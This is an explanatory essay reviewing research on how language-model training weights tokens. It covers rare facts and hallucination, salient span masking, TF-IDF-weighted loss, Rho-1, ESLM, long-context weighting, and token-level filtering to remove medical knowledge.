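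Other researchers explain the order of learning partly by how skills depend on each other. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where the difficulty depends on what the model already knows. For example, calculating x^8 is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a model that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times in a row. They also cite earlier work in which models learned skills one after another, like falling dominoes, and a study of language models that learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

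Minniti and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial tasks. When 64 tasks were equally difficult, the networks mostly learned the more frequent ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In a second test, some tasks were composites that built on simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the composite tasks came up 1.1 times as often. When the composite tasks came up five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently by finding shortcuts. Both frequency and dependencies therefore affected the order of learning in these tasks. Either could explain Wang and colleagues' finding that models learn code late, because code may be both rarer and more dependent on other skills.

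A model can thus learn a rare skill early if that skill relies mostly on common ones. A model that has learned how English forms plurals can probably form the plural of a noun it has seen only once. General knowledge helps much less with a drug's dose, because it may narrow the range but rarely determines the number. The limits on rare knowledge should therefore be most severe for arbitrary facts, which the model can only memorize.

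### Rare facts that matter

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyzes an idealized model that receives a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. The true statements are arbitrary facts, and there are vastly more plausible false ones. Guo and Li proved that when the model doesn't have enough memory for all these facts, it achieves the lowest average log loss by giving high confidence to every true statement and the same high confidence to some of the false ones, while giving the remaining false ones a probability of zero. Forgetting some of the facts, or becoming less sure of them all, would result in a higher loss.

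The reason is that telling facts from similar falsehoods takes memory. Suppose a program must accept every fact but may also accept a fraction ε of the false statements. Guo and Li proved that it needs about log2(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. An error rate of 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.1% takes 10. Each halving of the error rate takes one more bit per fact but removes only half as many errors as the previous halving. A model that has other uses for its memory will therefore stop well before it has removed all the errors. Guo and Li found the same tendency when they trained small models on random strings and fine-tuned larger language models on invented identification numbers and real ISBNs.

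The theorem treats all facts as interchangeable, so it doesn't predict which ones a model will fail to store. Guo and Li argue informally that language and reasoning take up memory before arbitrary facts do, because they affect the loss more. This matches Gu and colleagues' account, in which a model uses no capacity on rare facts until it has stored more useful patterns. Together, these results suggest that a chatbot will use little memory on a rarely mentioned drug dose and may state the wrong dose confidently, though neither proves that this will happen in a real chatbot.

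Guo and Li suggest two remedies: fine-tuning the model on the facts, which encourages it to use more memory for them, or connecting it to a database where it can look them up.

### Does scale reach rare facts in time?

Defenders of equal weighting can reply that larger models will eventually learn the rare facts too. Gu and colleagues' results partly support this, since the threshold frequency for learning a fact falls faster than model size grows. At their measured exponent, a model a hundred times larger learns facts about two hundred times rarer, and a large enough model with enough training can learn any fact that appears in the text.

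Results from the LMEnt models are less encouraging. Going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but had little effect on rarer ones. By Gu and colleagues' exponent, an increase of this size should lower the threshold about eightfold. The two findings are compatible if the 1-billion-parameter model's threshold was still around 100 passages, but Gottesman and colleagues did not test larger models. Gu and colleagues studied real facts in model families from 2023 and 2024, so applying their exponent to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

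Scaling up a model is also an inefficient way to teach it any particular fact. Suppose a drug's dose comes up once in a hundred million tokens, a tenth of the threshold frequency. A developer could make the model about seven times larger, or make the dose come up ten times as often. In a training run of 300 billion tokens, the second option would add 27,000 mentions, which at 20 tokens each would take up about 0.0002% of the text. According to Gu and colleagues' theory, multiplying the loss on the dose by ten would have much the same effect without any extra text.

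This takes up a substantial share of the training text when there are many such facts. Doing the same for 10,000 drugs would take up nearly 2%, and Gu and colleagues found that training on a large share of biographies made their models worse at other things. When biographies made up 30% of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on five general tests fell by about 2%, and it still had not learned the biographies. Equal weighting is therefore inefficient for a limited set of facts that a developer already knows to be important. For the rest of the tail, giving some facts more weight means giving others less, so someone has to decide which facts to favor.

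## Does extra weight on names, dates and other content words help?

Extra training on names and dates makes a model noticeably better at answering factual questions from memory. It helps most when the answers are names, and it makes the model worse at some other tasks. GPT-3 was trained with equal token weights and has sixteen times as many parameters as the entity-trained model it is compared with in the GPT-3 paper. It scored higher than that model on one of three question sets and lower on the other two.

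### Hiding one name at a time

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced salient span masking for a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before filling a gap in a text. Ordinary masked training hides random tokens, many of which can be restored without factual knowledge. In "The pound is the currency of the UK", grammar is enough to restore "of", but restoring "UK" requires knowing which country uses the pound. Guu and colleagues wanted more gaps that require factual knowledge, so they prepared each sentence as follows.

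1. An entity recognizer, a program based on BERT, marks names such as "United Kingdom".
2. A search pattern finds dates such as "July 1969".
3. The program picks one of these spans and replaces it with a blank.
4. The model fills in the blank, and only the hidden tokens count towards the loss.

In the Marie Curie sentence, the blank could replace "Marie Curie" or "Warsaw" but never "was". The visible words all have a weight of zero.

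REALM correctly answered 38.2% of a set of real Google queries when trained with salient span masking, 35.3% when training hid random spans, and 32.3% when it hid random tokens. Guu and colleagues noted that earlier work had found no such benefit in standard BERT training, and suggested that learning to look things up needs a more consistent signal. Their result therefore left open whether the method would help a model that relies on memory alone.

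### Answering from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, the work cited in the GPT-3 paper. They used Google's T5, a model that reads a text with gaps and writes out the missing words. After its normal pre-training, they trained it for another 100,000 steps with salient span masking. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers and tested it without any documents to consult, which they called closed-book question answering.

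On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz-league websites, the extra training raised the 11-billion-parameter model's test score from 50.1% to 60.5%. Scores rose less on two sets of questions taken from web searches, from 37.2% to 40.8% on WebQuestions and from 32.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions. A version of about the same size trained only on unlabelled text improved by 9.1, 7.2 and 2.4 points on the three sets. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Studying Strategically* that going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters had improved T5's TriviaQA score by only about 7 points, so the choice of what to hide mattered more than nearly quadrupling the model's size.

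The gain might have come from the choice of sentences, since the extra training used only those containing a name or a date. Roberts and colleagues checked this by training on the same sentences with random spans hidden instead. They saw no significant improvement, so the gain depended on hiding the names and dates. The result fits Gu and colleagues' theory that a model learns rarer facts when they count for more in the loss, although Roberts and colleagues did not measure how often each fact appeared. They also cautioned that their training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

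### The comparison with GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper compared the two approaches on the same three sets of questions. Its results, in percent, were:

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| T5 with salient span masking | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one example | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
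| GPT-3, several examples | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

GPT-3 beat the entity-trained T5 on TriviaQA even without examples, and by almost 11 points with several. It lost by 3 points on WebQuestions and by 7 on Natural Questions. WebQuestions is close to a tie, because Roberts and colleagues' own paper reports 40.8% for the entity-trained T5, slightly below GPT-3's best score, and 42.8% for their other 11-billion-parameter version.

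GPT-3's losses to T5 are weak evidence against equal weighting, because Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned T5 on thousands of similar questions, while GPT-3 had only a few in its prompt. Fine-tuning matters a great deal on Natural Questions. BART, a model similar to T5, still got about 20% right when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned it from random parameters, without pre-training. On WebQuestions, GPT-3's score almost tripled when its prompt included several examples, so much of its difficulty was probably with the style of the questions and answers. But Brown and colleagues also suggested that Natural Questions requires very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia, which may have tested the limits of GPT-3's capacity. If so, extra weight on such facts could have helped.

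The TriviaQA result shows that a large enough model can learn this kind of fact with equal weights, but not whether entity training would have let GPT-3 reach the same result with less computation. Giving a model of GPT-3's size the same extra training would test this directly, but in *Salient Span Masking for Temporal Understanding* (2023), Cole, Chaudhary and colleagues knew of no one who had tried salient span masking on extremely large models.

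### Where hiding names stops helping

In a broader test, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*, gave a 140-million-parameter BART extra training on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it on nine tasks. They changed only what the extra training hid. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | No extra training | Random tokens hidden | Names and dates hidden |
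|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.6 |
| Filling in facts about an entity (ZSRE) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Cause and effect (ROPES) | 46.6 | 44.6 | 50.5 |
| Procedures (WIQA) | 71.2 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| Conversation (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Hiding names helped most on tasks that centre on entities. On WIQA, hiding names did worse than no extra training, and 3.7 points worse than training on the same text with BART's original objective, which is to restore a damaged passage in full. Conversation scores also fell, but hiding random tokens lowered them just as much, so the focus on names did not cause the drop. Ye and colleagues thought that training a model to fill in short gaps prepares it badly for writing long replies. They recommended hiding whatever most resembles the answers the final task requires.

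The gain on TriviaQA was also much smaller than T5's, at 1.8 points, and more than half of it came from simply training longer on Wikipedia. A 406-million-parameter BART gained 2.0 points. The benefit may grow with model size, but BART and T5 differ in other ways.

A program can also learn which words to hide. Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to read a paragraph and guess which words were the answer to a quiz question it hadn't seen. They then hid those words when training BART. This raised BART's TriviaQA score to 24.7%, slightly above that of a BART almost three times the size without this training. It brought no clear benefit on Natural Questions, where all the methods scored about the same.

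Learned masks can also fit their training task too closely. In the 2021 study, a network trained on ZSRE did slightly better than salient span masking when a kind of fact, such as a person's employer, had come up in training (20.4% against 20.0%), and slightly worse when it had not (2.9% against 3.2%). Salient span masking, which hides names and dates, is cruder but doesn't require anyone to predict the questions.

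Names may not be special, either. In *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models*, Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) trained a small T5 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on questions about them. The model scored 51.2% when fine-tuned on questions alone. Training on the passages first raised the score to 53.5% with random masks, 56.1% with names hidden, and 55.8% with the masks on groups of words that often occur together, such as "the united states". The difference between the last two scores is well within the variation between runs, and finding these word groups requires no entity recognizer. Hiding a whole phrase prevents the model from guessing one word from its neighbours, so both methods may help because they leave gaps that are hard to guess from nearby words.

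Wallat and colleagues also found that the model forgot much of what it had already learned when it was fine-tuned on questions. When they penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most for the passages, scores rose by an average of 23%. The penalty had a much larger effect than the choice of mask, and it also reduced the differences between masks. For a model trained in several stages, retaining facts can therefore matter more than giving them extra weight at the start.

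Cole and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter T5 on three sets of questions about time, such as how long a shower takes. They reported that salient span masking improved the average score by 5.8 points, but that figure matches the gap to others' best published results. Compared with the same T5 without the extra training, the average rose by 2.2 points, from 56.3 to 58.5. Without fine-tuning on the conversation task, the gain on that task was 30 points, so fine-tuning could also supply most of the benefit there.

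Hiding names but not dates still helped with questions about time. Cole and colleagues found that 45% of the sentences with names also contained an expression of time, and suggested that the method works mainly by selecting informative sentences. This conflicts with Roberts and colleagues' experiment, in which training on the same sentences with random spans hidden did not help. That experiment is the more direct test, although it used only factual questions; Cole and colleagues left testing their explanation to future work. The disagreement matters for left-to-right models because, if selecting sentences is enough, a developer can include more of them in the training text without changing the loss.

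### Weighting words in a left-to-right model

A left-to-right model learns to predict every token rather than fill in chosen blanks, so a developer who wants to emphasize content words has to change their weights in the loss. Li, Larson and Leach (2026) did this in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, using TF-IDF, a formula from search engines. As of September 2026, they describe equal weighting as the typical way to train large language models.

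They multiply each token's loss by a weight proportional to tf × idf. The term frequency, tf, is the number of times the token occurs in its own stretch of text. The inverse document frequency, idf, is higher for tokens that occur in few other texts:

idf = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1

Here N is the number of texts in the last 16 batches and df is the number of those texts that contain the token. Dividing all the weights by their average keeps the mean weight at 1. Because the weights depend on the token to be predicted, they shift the model's calibration.

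With 8 texts per batch, N is 128. A word like "the" that appears in every text has an idf of 1, and a name that appears in only one has an idf of 5.2. But tf can cancel this difference. If a passage contains "the" twelve times and the name once, "the" has a tf × idf of 12 and the name has 5.2. The name scores higher than "the" only if the passage mentions it at least three times. Li and colleagues describe the method as reducing the weight of words like "the", but in long passages it mostly favours words that the passage repeats. A rare name may also lose weight because the model splits it into pieces that are common in other words.

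Li and colleagues wanted to stop models from reciting their training text. They fine-tuned five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary texts, into which they had inserted 100 Wikipedia passages ten times each. They then gave each model the start of an inserted passage and measured the longest run of tokens that its continuation shared with the original.

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The weighted loss shortened the longest shared run by 14% on average across the five models, but the runs were already very short, at 2.4 to 4.5 tokens, and the smallest model showed almost no change. When Li and colleagues trained all of that model's parameters, ordinary training led to much more copying, with an average run of 8.3 tokens. The weighted loss cut this by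 58%, to 3.5 tokens. The longest run in any test fell from 128 tokens, the full length of the continuation, to 18.

Other measures changed little. Perplexity on new Wikipedia text improved in five of the six set-ups and got slightly worse in the other, and the quality of summaries was about the same. On a reading test, the share of answers that matched exactly fell in all six set-ups, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. These drops are small, but their consistency suggests that the extra weight slightly hurts performance on this test.

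None of this shows that the weights help a model learn facts. The reading test supplies a passage that contains the answer, so it doesn't measure what the model remembers. A model that copies less may even remember less. One inserted passage continued with a company of 65 soldiers moving to Little Rock in November 1860. The model with ordinary training reproduced this word for word, while the one with weighted training wrote about the arsenal closing in 1917. Failing to reproduce the original is an improvement when the text is a copyrighted poem, but it could be a serious error when the text gives a drug's dose.

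Li and colleagues also started from models that already knew English. They warn that reducing the weight of common words from the start of pre-training could slow the learning of grammar. To avoid a similar problem, *BRENT* (2023) trained a Norwegian masked model by hiding some random spans along with names and dates, so that the model would keep learning the patterns of the language.

### Small words that change the meaning

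Methods that favour names and rare words can miss the most important word in a sentence. In the warning "Patients on this drug should not take ibuprofen," that word is "not". A model that leaves it out gets every name right but gives dangerous advice. Salient span masking never hides "not", so the model can learn to use the word when filling in a name but never has to predict it. Equal weighting would give "not" and "ibuprofen" the same weight, but the TF-IDF formula gives "ibuprofen" about three times as much if "not" appears in half of the 128 recent texts and "ibuprofen" only in this one.

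"Unless" and the minus sign in "−5 °C" have the same problem, since neither is a name and both are common in some kinds of text. A dose such as "5 mg" is neither a name nor a date, so the original form of salient span masking would normally skip it too. *MaskSearch* (2025), which uses the technique to train models that search for information, extends it to numbers and specialist terms. That would cover the dose but still miss the "not" in front of it. By contrast, the masks that Ye and colleagues' network learned from TriviaQA covered fewer numbers than salient span masking did, presumably because the answers to quiz questions are more often names.

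The word "not" is so common that a model gets plenty of practice with its grammar, as defenders of entity weighting can point out. But whether a particular drug's leaflet says "should" or "should not" is an arbitrary fact that the model has to memorize, just like the dose. Raising the weight of every "not" would be a poor solution, because the model would then write "not" too often, and most uses of the word, as in "not only", matter little. The importance of a "not" depends on the sentence around it, which a fixed weight for each kind of word can't take into account.

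## Can a training procedure find the tokens worth learning?

A training procedure can score each token in its context and train the model only on the tokens that score well. In experiments so far, the gains have been large when developers chose a set of good text to guide the scores, and small otherwise, so much of the benefit seems to come from the chosen text.

### Which tokens a model still learns from

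In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) began by tracking the loss on individual tokens. They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters and prior general pre-training, on another 15 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens, and they fitted a straight line to each token's losses across these measurements.

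The loss fell by more than 0.2 nats on 26% of the tokens and rose by more than 0.2 nats on 12%. It hardly changed on the rest, staying low on 51% and high on 11%. A loss counts as low here if it is no higher than the average at the end of training. We would expect a model that already knows English to have a low loss on many tokens. Even so, ordinary training computed a loss on every token and made clear progress on about a quarter of them.

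Filtering whole documents does not solve this, as one page in the training data shows. The page comes from a forum for people preparing for a business school entrance test, and it contains an algebra problem about a couple who have a child every J years, with a good explanation of the answer. Between the posts are the writers' test scores, the dates they joined and the number of "kudos" each has received. A developer who filters whole documents can't keep the algebra without also training the model to predict these details.

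### How Rho-1 scores a token

Lin and colleagues called their solution selective language modeling, and the models they trained with it Rho-1. It has three steps.

1. Train a reference model on chosen text. For mathematics, they collected half a billion tokens of curated material and synthetic material written by GPT models, and trained a copy of the base model on it for three passes.
2. Compute each token's excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model.
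3. In each batch, rank the tokens by excess loss and train only on the top 60% (for the 1.1-billion-parameter model) or 70% (for a 7-billion-parameter one).

The other tokens get a weight of zero, but the model still uses them as context. The example below calculates the score for three tokens from a page like the one on the forum, with made-up probabilities.

| Token | Probability, model in training | Probability, reference model | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss |
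|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket of a formula | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Number of kudos | 0.010 | 0.011 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 0.10 |
| Next term in the algebra | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The bracket and the kudos both score low, the first because both models predict it well and the second because both predict them poorly. The algebra scores high because the reference model has learned something the model in training has not. Ranking tokens by their loss alone would have put the kudos first.

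With a 60% cut-off, though, the procedure would keep about two of these three tokens, and the second would be the kudos. Similarly, if only about a quarter of tokens show a clear fall in loss, keeping 60% of a batch means keeping many that don't. Rho-1 therefore works more by discarding the least promising tokens than by singling out the best ones. In a short test on 5 billion tokens, keeping about 60% worked best.

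The score also doesn't distinguish a random token from one that the reference model never learned. Suppose the web text contains a drug's dose, the reference text doesn't mention the drug, and both models give the right number a probability of 0.01. The excess loss is then zero, so the dose ranks below the kudos.

### The reference model changes the target

The excess loss comes from RHO-LOSS, an earlier method for selecting training examples. Lin and colleagues explain that RHO-LOSS trained its small model on a random sample of held-out data, so a high score meant that an example was learnable but not yet learned. For Rho-1, they trained the small model on text they wanted the main model to resemble, so a high score can also mean that a token is typical of that text.

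The weights in Rho-1 depend on the token to be predicted, so they change the probabilities a perfect model would learn. Suppose that after "The answer is", web pages continue with a number 60% of the time and with "obvious" 40% of the time, while a reference model trained on worked solutions assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A model that has learned the web's probabilities then has an excess loss of ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 on the number and ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 on "obvious".

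If the cut-off is at zero, training counts the number and ignores "obvious", so the number's probability rises above 0.6. It stops rising at 0.9, because beyond that point "obvious" has a positive excess loss and starts to count. The model ends up with the reference model's probabilities instead of the web's. The real cut-off varies from batch to batch, so the match would be looser, but the model would still move toward the reference model's probabilities. Selecting tokens by excess loss therefore partly trains a model to imitate the reference model, and through it the chosen text.

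### How much of the gain comes from the chosen text?

Lin and colleagues compared Rho-1 with the same base models trained on the same 15 billion tokens of web mathematics, but with equal token weights. Across nine tests, Rho-1's average accuracy was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for equal weighting, in the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 66.2%, compared with 55.8%, in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. Rho-1 reached the accuracy of the models trained with equal weights five to ten times sooner.

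But the reference model had seen half a billion tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics, and the ordinary models had not. Lin and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model trained directly on that material with equal weights, which would be the obvious control. Some of their evidence that selecting tokens helps with later tasks is also less independent than it looks, because they measured the loss on MetaMath, a set of synthetic maths questions that was also one of the sources of the reference text.

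Rho-1 includes one experiment without curated data, in which the reference model was trained on the web mathematics itself. The average on six of the tests rose 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the curated reference text, the average on the same six tests rose 22.6 points, to 44.1%. The 3.3-point gain was also the best of 21 settings, and two of the settings that dropped half the tokens did worse than equal weights. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because the one without curated data used a different score, which kept tokens on which the reference model had a low loss and fairly low uncertainty about what came next. Still, most of the 22.6-point gain appears to have depended on the curated text.

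Fine-tuning also removed much of Rho-1's advantage. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller Rho-1 model led its ordinary counterpart by 23.4 points, and the larger one led its counterpart by 24.0. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on 69,000 worked solutions, the leads shrank to 8.0 and 3.8 points. Rho-1's early lead probably came partly from familiarity with worked solutions, which the ordinary models also gained from fine-tuning.

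The method also helped outside mathematics. When Lin and colleagues trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, web mathematics and code, selecting tokens raised its average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points. They had trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from open datasets of instructions and answers, so the same doubt applies.

Training only on selected tokens considerably raised the model's loss on the others. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this, but they warned that the model might overfit to the reference text and suggested keeping some of the ordinary loss. They tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and datasets of up to 100 billion tokens, and they thought very large models might learn to focus on useful text without any selection.

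### Selecting tokens without a reference model

*ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) avoids the reference model by using scores from the model being trained. To save compute, it first runs a batch of texts through only the first few layers of the model and drops the texts that look easiest. It then runs the whole model on the remaining texts and drops the easiest tokens from the loss. One version measures difficulty by the loss, and the other by the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Bal and colleagues usually dropped between 5% and 20% at each stage.

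This is quite a different idea of a useful token. Of the three tokens in the table above, ESLM would drop the bracket and keep the algebra and the kudos. It would also keep the drug's dose, which Rho-1 would skip. But it also keeps noise, because a random number has a high loss no matter how long training lasts.

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on two mixtures of text from seven sources. One mixture had equal shares from each source, and an automatic method called DoReMi set the shares in the other. Every method used the same amount of computation at a given model size. The revised version of their paper gives average scores on nine tests of language and knowledge.

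| Parameters and mixture | Equal token weights | Rho-1 | ESLM (loss) | ESLM (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, equal shares | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.394 | 0.390 |
| 124 million, DoReMi | 0.396 | 0.391 | 0.399 | 0.396 |
| 350 million, equal shares | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 350 million, DoReMi | 0.441 | 0.435 | 0.438 | 0.444 |
| 774 million, equal shares | 0.438 | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.438 |
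| 774 million, DoReMi | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.447 | 0.447 |

The ranking changes between the fourth and fifth rows. In the fourth, ESLM scores above equal weights and Rho-1 scores below them, while in the fifth Rho-1 comes first. The differences are also small compared with the errors. In the fourth row, ESLM leads equal weights by 0.003, but the standard errors of the individual tests imply an error of about 0.006 on each average. Part of that lead is one extra correct answer on COPA, a test with only 100 questions. The differences between models may be somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the models all answered the same questions. However, the errors don't include the variation between training runs, and Bal and colleagues reported each model's best score at any point during training.

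The entropy version of ESLM scored at least as high as equal weights in all six rows and at most 0.007 higher, which is weak evidence of a small benefit. Rho-1 had no consistent advantage. However, for its reference model, Bal and colleagues used an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same mixture instead of on curated text, so their results are not a good test of Rho-1 as Lin and colleagues designed it. The results suggest that excess loss helps very little when the reference model wasn't trained on better text.

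Bal and colleagues put more emphasis on computation. At 124 million parameters, ESLM needed 16% fewer arithmetic operations than ordinary training to reach the same validation loss. Dropping only whole texts saved 15%, while dropping only tokens saved 2%. The small saving from dropping tokens makes sense, because easy tokens hardly change the model anyway. Rho-1 needed 12% more operations than ordinary training, including those used to run its reference model.

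Training on randomly selected tokens took almost four times as many operations as ordinary training. Bal and colleagues take this as proof that the choice of tokens matters. But the figure is surprisingly high, because the loss on a random sample of tokens is still an unbiased estimate of the loss on all tokens.

The savings in arithmetic did not shorten training. Ordinary training reached the target loss in 5.3 hours, ESLM in 9.9 to 11.7 hours and Rho-1 in 17.9 hours. Graphics processors are fast at large, regular calculations, and skipping scattered tokens breaks these up. Bal and colleagues hope that future hardware will handle this better. For now, equal weighting is the fastest of the three ways to reach a given loss, at least at this size.

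Noise seems to reduce the savings, as one would expect from a method that keeps whatever tokens the model finds hard to predict. When Bal and colleagues replaced 5% of the target tokens with random ones, ESLM needed 5.4% fewer operations than ordinary training.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

A token can also be worth more training because predicting it depends on text from many pages earlier. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* scores tokens by comparing the loss of a model given 32,000 preceding tokens with that of a model given 8,000. The weight grows with the absolute difference between the two losses.

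Its example comes from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, in which the character Melquíades reappears after 10,000 tokens without a mention. The loss on "Mel", the first piece of his name, is 4.84 nats with the short context and 3.76 with the long one, so its score is 1.08. The last piece, "ades", scores almost zero because it is easy to predict with either context. The word "one" in the same sentence scores only 0.14 because it is about equally hard to predict with either.

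The experiments extended the context of Llama-3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, using several kinds of weights. Three of the results show what was gained and lost:

| Weights | LongBench (long texts) | RULER (long texts) | MMLU (short questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Top-scoring tokens only, original model as the short-context scorer | 45.1 | 90.4 | 63.7 |
| Top-scoring tokens only, model in training as the short-context scorer | 46.5 | 90.4 | 60.2 |

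The weights that helped most with long texts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by three points. More cautious weights avoided this loss but gained less than a point on either long-text test. Another variant gave every token a graded weight based on the original model's scores, and it did slightly worse on LongBench than equal weights. Unequal weights can shift a model's abilities in a chosen direction, but the improvements here were modest.

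### Removing a subject token by token

The clearest evidence that token weights matter comes from an attempt to keep a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during pre-training, because users can often get around safeguards that developers add later. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

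Rathi and Radford first had to decide which tokens were medical. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many features that each respond to a particular kind of text. They had another model describe the features of Google's Gemma 2 and kept 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not only its last word. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute. It reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computing.

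They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking gives medical tokens a weight of zero but leaves them visible to the model. Removal gives them a weight of zero and also replaces them with a marker, so the model never sees them. For comparison, they trained other models on text with whole medical documents removed.

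Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering documents. At 521 million parameters, it did less damage to the models' predictions of biology papers for the same damage to their predictions of medical papers. Medical passages often appear in documents on other subjects, so a document filter must either let them through or discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages, which suggests that even brief passages can affect what a model learns.

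The effect grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model could match the loss on medical text of a model trained with token removal using about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology questions, but not on other sciences or non-science subjects.

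The factor of seven thousand applies to removing the tokens. Loss masking, which gives them a weight of zero but still lets the model read them, has a weaker effect. A model that never has to predict "catheter" can still learn something about the word by using it to predict the words that follow. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers to see how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. Models trained with removal needed about four times as many tokens as models trained with loss masking to catch up with an ordinary model.

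These results confirm that weights affect what a language model knows at the end of pre-training, as the theory of limited training suggests. They don't show that raising a weight works as well as setting it to zero, because a model cannot easily learn what it is never trained on, but extra weight on a fact may have no effect if the model can't yet learn it. Still, the classifier avoids a weakness of fixed lists of important words, which treat a word the same way wherever it appears. In principle, a similar classifier could give more weight to the "not" in a drug warning without changing the weight of any other "not", although Rathi and Radford did not test this.

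### Choosing documents is already a weighting

Developers who weight every token in a batch equally have usually weighted the text already, by leaving out some documents and repeating others. GPT-3's developers, for example, repeated Wikipedia. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* attributes many of the gains of modern language models to better choices of training text, such as adding code to improve reasoning or including clean text written by other models.

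Such choices can determine whether a model has an ability at all. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests when trained on general web pages, so they switched to an educational subset of the same collection. Lin and colleagues note that RedPajama-Data-v2, a large public dataset, includes more than 40 quality measures for filtering and reweighting its documents. DoReMi uses excess loss to choose the mixture of data sources, but calculates it for whole sources instead of single tokens.

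The GPT-2 experiments tested both weighting sources and weighting tokens. DoReMi's mixture takes 23% of its text from Wikipedia and 4% from scientific papers on arXiv, while the other mixture takes 14% from each. With equal token weights, switching to DoReMi's mixture raised the average score by 0.010 at 124 million parameters and by 0.013 at 350 million. At both sizes, no method of selecting tokens gained as much over equal weights on either mixture. Token selection did better at 774 million parameters, where the best method added 0.007 and the new mixture added only 0.001. But weighting whole texts is simpler and avoids the scattered calculations that slowed ESLM down. Wang and colleagues also reweighted whole texts when they used learning times to speed up training.

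Frontier models, the most capable of their time, do not learn from all existing text equally either. Rathi and Radford report that most of the companies that build them filter their training data for safety, among other steps. The GPT-3 paper's complaint about equal weighting is therefore misleading about training as a whole, but it is accurate within a document, because choosing documents cannot separate the algebra from the kudos on the same page.

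### Who or what defines importance?

Each of these methods defines importance differently, so they can treat the same token differently. For the dose in a drug leaflet, Rho-1 would train on the token if its reference model had learned that dose from the reference text. ESLM would train on it as long as the model had trouble predicting it, and would do the same for a serial number on the packaging. Weighting by distant context would favour it only if the leaflet had given the dose many pages earlier. Rathi and Radford's filter would delete it, because they wanted a model with no medical knowledge.

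ESLM comes closest to selecting tokens without human judgment. But it selects them by difficulty, which only measures how poorly the model predicts them, and many tokens that are hard to predict are not useful to learn. The other methods rely more openly on human decisions, such as the choice of mathematical text for Rho-1's reference model and where to draw the line between medicine and biology.

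Lin and colleagues suggest training a reference model on helpful, truthful and harmless text so that a base model would pick up these qualities during pre-training. A hospital could ask pharmacists to assemble the reference text, and doses would score highly. The procedure would find the right tokens because the pharmacists had already decided which facts matter, and it would miss any fact they forgot to include.

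## Does predicting one token at a time prevent models from learning to plan?

Models trained mainly to predict the next token can learn to plan, at least over short distances. Researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. But next-token training can fail completely on a small puzzle that requires looking ahead.

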